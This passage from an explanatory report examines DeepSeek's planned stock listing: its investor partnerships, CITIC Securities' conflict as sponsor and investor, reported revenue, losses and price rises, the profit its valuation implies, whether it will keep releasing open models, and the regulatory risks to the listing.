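The other investors would get cash only if their partnership sold DeepSeek shares and passed on the money. Liang decides when it does this, unless the private agreements say otherwise. Chinese rules also generally limit large shareholders to selling 1% of a company in ordinary trading and 2% in block trades every 90 days. The two partnerships would own about 22% of DeepSeek after the listing. If regulators treated them as one shareholder, selling their whole stake in these ways would take almost two years.

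### CITIC Securities as adviser and investor

An investment subsidiary of CITIC Securities owns 7.65% of Hangzhou Chengyan, the second holding partnership. In China, the firm that brings a company to market, called its "sponsor", vouches for the accuracy of the prospectus, so owning a large stake in the company creates a conflict of interest.

The rules allow a sponsor to own shares but require it to review and disclose the conflict. If the sponsor and its affiliates own more than 7% of the company, it generally has to share the job with an unconnected firm, which takes the lead. CITIC is well under this limit because its 7.65% stake in the partnership equals about 1.3% of DeepSeek.

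A 2016 rule of the Securities Association of China, the industry's self-regulatory body, may cause more trouble. It bars a securities firm's investment subsidiary from buying into a company once the firm has signed an agreement to advise on the company's listing or has in substance begun the work. CITIC had reportedly begun due diligence by 9 September, before the partnership's contributions rose at the end of October. Perhaps the subsidiary had committed its money earlier, regulators do not count early due diligence as the start of the work, or they have relaxed the rule. DeepSeek could expect questions about the dates during the exchange's review.

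CITIC's stake in DeepSeek could matter more to it than its IPO fees. Suppose DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan in the IPO and paid CITIC 2% of it, or 1 billion. CITIC's investment of about 8 billion yuan would gain 800 million for every 10% the shares rose above the second-round price. STAR Market sponsors also have to buy some shares at the IPO price and keep them for two years, which gives them a reason not to set the price too high. But for an offering of this size, the rules cap that purchase at 1 billion yuan, much less than CITIC already has in DeepSeek.

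### Revenue and losses

DeepSeek has not published its accounts. In August, The Information published the first detailed figures, from two people with knowledge of the company's finances, in *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. Chinese journalists, including 张 (2026) in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, relayed them in more detail.

| | 2025 | January to July 2026 |
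|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About 48 million yuan | 475 million yuan |
| Net loss | 935 million yuan | 715 million yuan |
| Spending on AI infrastructure | 1.2 billion yuan | 11 billion yuan |
| Gross margin | Not reported | 44.6% |

DeepSeek's average monthly loss rose from about 78 million yuan in 2025 to 102 million in 2026. Zhang describes the loss as shrinking, but the total losses for the two years cover periods of different length.

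DeepSeek's reported costs will rise. Revenue plus the net loss gives total costs of roughly 1.2 billion yuan for the seven months, far below the 11 billion spent on infrastructure. The remaining 9.8 billion must be mostly equipment or advance payments, which companies record as costs over several years. Spread over five years, it would add about 2 billion yuan a year to DeepSeek's costs.

DeepSeek's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service, was 82.9% for the API but only 44.6% for the whole company. If nearly all the revenue came from the API, serving paying customers cost about 81 million yuan, and other direct costs, presumably mostly for the free chatbot, came to another 182 million. Free users may therefore have cost DeepSeek more than twice as much as paying ones, which may help explain why it limited free use in November.

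DeepSeek has also raised its prices. From 17 August, a million tokens of output from V4-Pro cost $3.96 at busy times and $1.98 at others, up from $0.87. For the smaller V4-Flash, the peak price rose from 2 yuan to 9, according to 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026). Both models were still cheap by industry standards. 张 put the same amount of output at $15 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

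DeepSeek's annualised revenue had reached 1 billion dollars by late September, up from less than 500 million a few months earlier, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. Prices had more than doubled for much of the service, which could account for most of the increase. Revenue could fall if customers move to cheaper models.

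The API is the only large source of income with available figures. DeepSeek does not sell chatbot subscriptions, and no source gives a value for the business some of its investors plan to do with it. In September it advertised 150 jobs in the team that builds the software around its agents, which could become another paid product.

### The profit that the price requires

The second round valued DeepSeek at about 600 billion yuan, roughly 90 times its annualised September revenue. Investors often value established companies at a multiple of yearly profit. At a multiple of 30, which is generous but not unusual for a growing technology company, DeepSeek would need to earn 20 billion yuan a year to justify that valuation. If it kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, it would need yearly sales of 80 billion yuan, about 12 times the September pace.

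That would only preserve the investors' money. For them to earn 15% a year for five years, the company's value would have to double, which at the same multiple would require a profit of 40 billion yuan on sales of 160 billion. Sales would have to grow by almost 90% a year over that period. DeepSeek's recent growth has been much faster, but from a tiny base.

Spending the new money will also make profits harder to reach at first. If DeepSeek spent 60% of the 156.5 billion yuan on data centres and spread the cost over five years, its expenses would rise by about 19 billion yuan a year. The equipment would have to earn that much before it added to profit.

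Some investors told the magazine *Caijing* that DeepSeek's value depends less on current cash flow than on how good its future models are and whether it can reach AGI, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026). If DeepSeek built a model that could replace most office workers, 20 billion yuan a year would be a small sum. But nobody knows how likely that is, or how much of the profit DeepSeek would keep if it gave the model away.

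Market observers told the *Securities Times* that the valuation already reflected three to five years of expected growth. An unnamed insider quoted by 腾讯科技 was far more optimistic, expecting a market value of 1.5 to 2.5 trillion yuan after a listing. If new shareholders held 10% of the company after the listing, second-round investors' stakes would be worth 2.2 to 3.7 times what they paid, on paper. The article gives no calculation for the market-value range, and the lower end would require a yearly profit of 50 billion yuan at 30 times earnings.

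The insider may have been thinking of Zhipu, whose shares went on sale in Hong Kong in January 2026 at 116.2 Hong Kong dollars and at one point reached 2,980. But Zhipu's investors could sell after six months. DeepSeek's investors would have to hope that the price was still high several years after the listing, when many of them might want to sell at once.

### Whether DeepSeek will keep its models open

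Liang told investors in May that DeepSeek would keep releasing open models. During the second round, management again told prospective investors that the company would concentrate on frontier research, 钛媒体 reported. These are statements of intent; no reported term of either round requires DeepSeek to publish its models, and none concerns safety.

So far DeepSeek has kept publishing. It followed V4-Flash with V4.1 Flash in September, and in December it released the code it uses to run its models on Huawei's chips. The outside investors could not have stopped it, since they have almost no votes.

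Sceptics expect the pressure to come with the listing. Liu Xiaojie wrote that DeepSeek now had to deal with its investors' commercial expectations and more complicated investor relations. 钛媒体's columnist argued that the law protects public shareholders in ways that would restrict Liang. But a listed company can follow a policy its shareholders dislike if its founder has 90% of the votes and the prospectus disclosed the policy.

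Liang's need for revenue may threaten DeepSeek's open models more than his investors do. Serving 100 yuan of API sales costs DeepSeek about 17 yuan. Another company could download the same model, run it at twice the cost and still make a profit at half the price. This becomes more attractive as DeepSeek charges more, so open models limit how far it can raise prices. If DeepSeek needs 20 billion yuan of profit, it might stop releasing open models to remove that limit.

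On the other hand, openness is part of the reason developers use DeepSeek. Liang also claims that competitors would pay several times as much as DeepSeek to run its models, which would remove most of their advantage. DeepSeek could also compromise, as Alibaba has by publishing many of its Qwen models but keeping some of the largest, such as Qwen3-Max, to itself. If DeepSeek withheld its best model, the sceptics would have their first strong evidence. By December 2026 the new priorities had affected its prices and its limits on free users, but not what it published.

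DeepSeek's research focus may be widening. In May, Liang put robots last on his list, but in August DeepSeek bought shares in the robot maker Unitree, whose founder, Wang Xingxing, said the two companies had agreed to work together on AGI research, robots and AI models. In October, DeepSeek planned to invest in Winverse AI, a months-old start-up that develops AI models for robots and would be worth about 400 million dollars, according to the *Securities Times*. Liang was also reportedly considering setting up his own robotics team. The investments are small for DeepSeek, and Liang chose the projects himself, so they are weak evidence that investors are steering the research.

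### Political risk

A columnist at 钛媒体 guessed in July that DeepSeek was raising money again partly to bring in more state funds. State-backed investors supplied 27% of the second round, but no source reports that they asked for a say in which models DeepSeek publishes. No report on the two rounds says that the threat of an American blacklisting affected the price or the terms.

The Chinese state's clearest power over the investors is its control of the listing. The exchange must approve DeepSeek's application, and the national securities regulator must then register it. Regulators can still halt the listing after that, as they did with Ant in 2020, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant had both approvals and had already taken orders for its shares.
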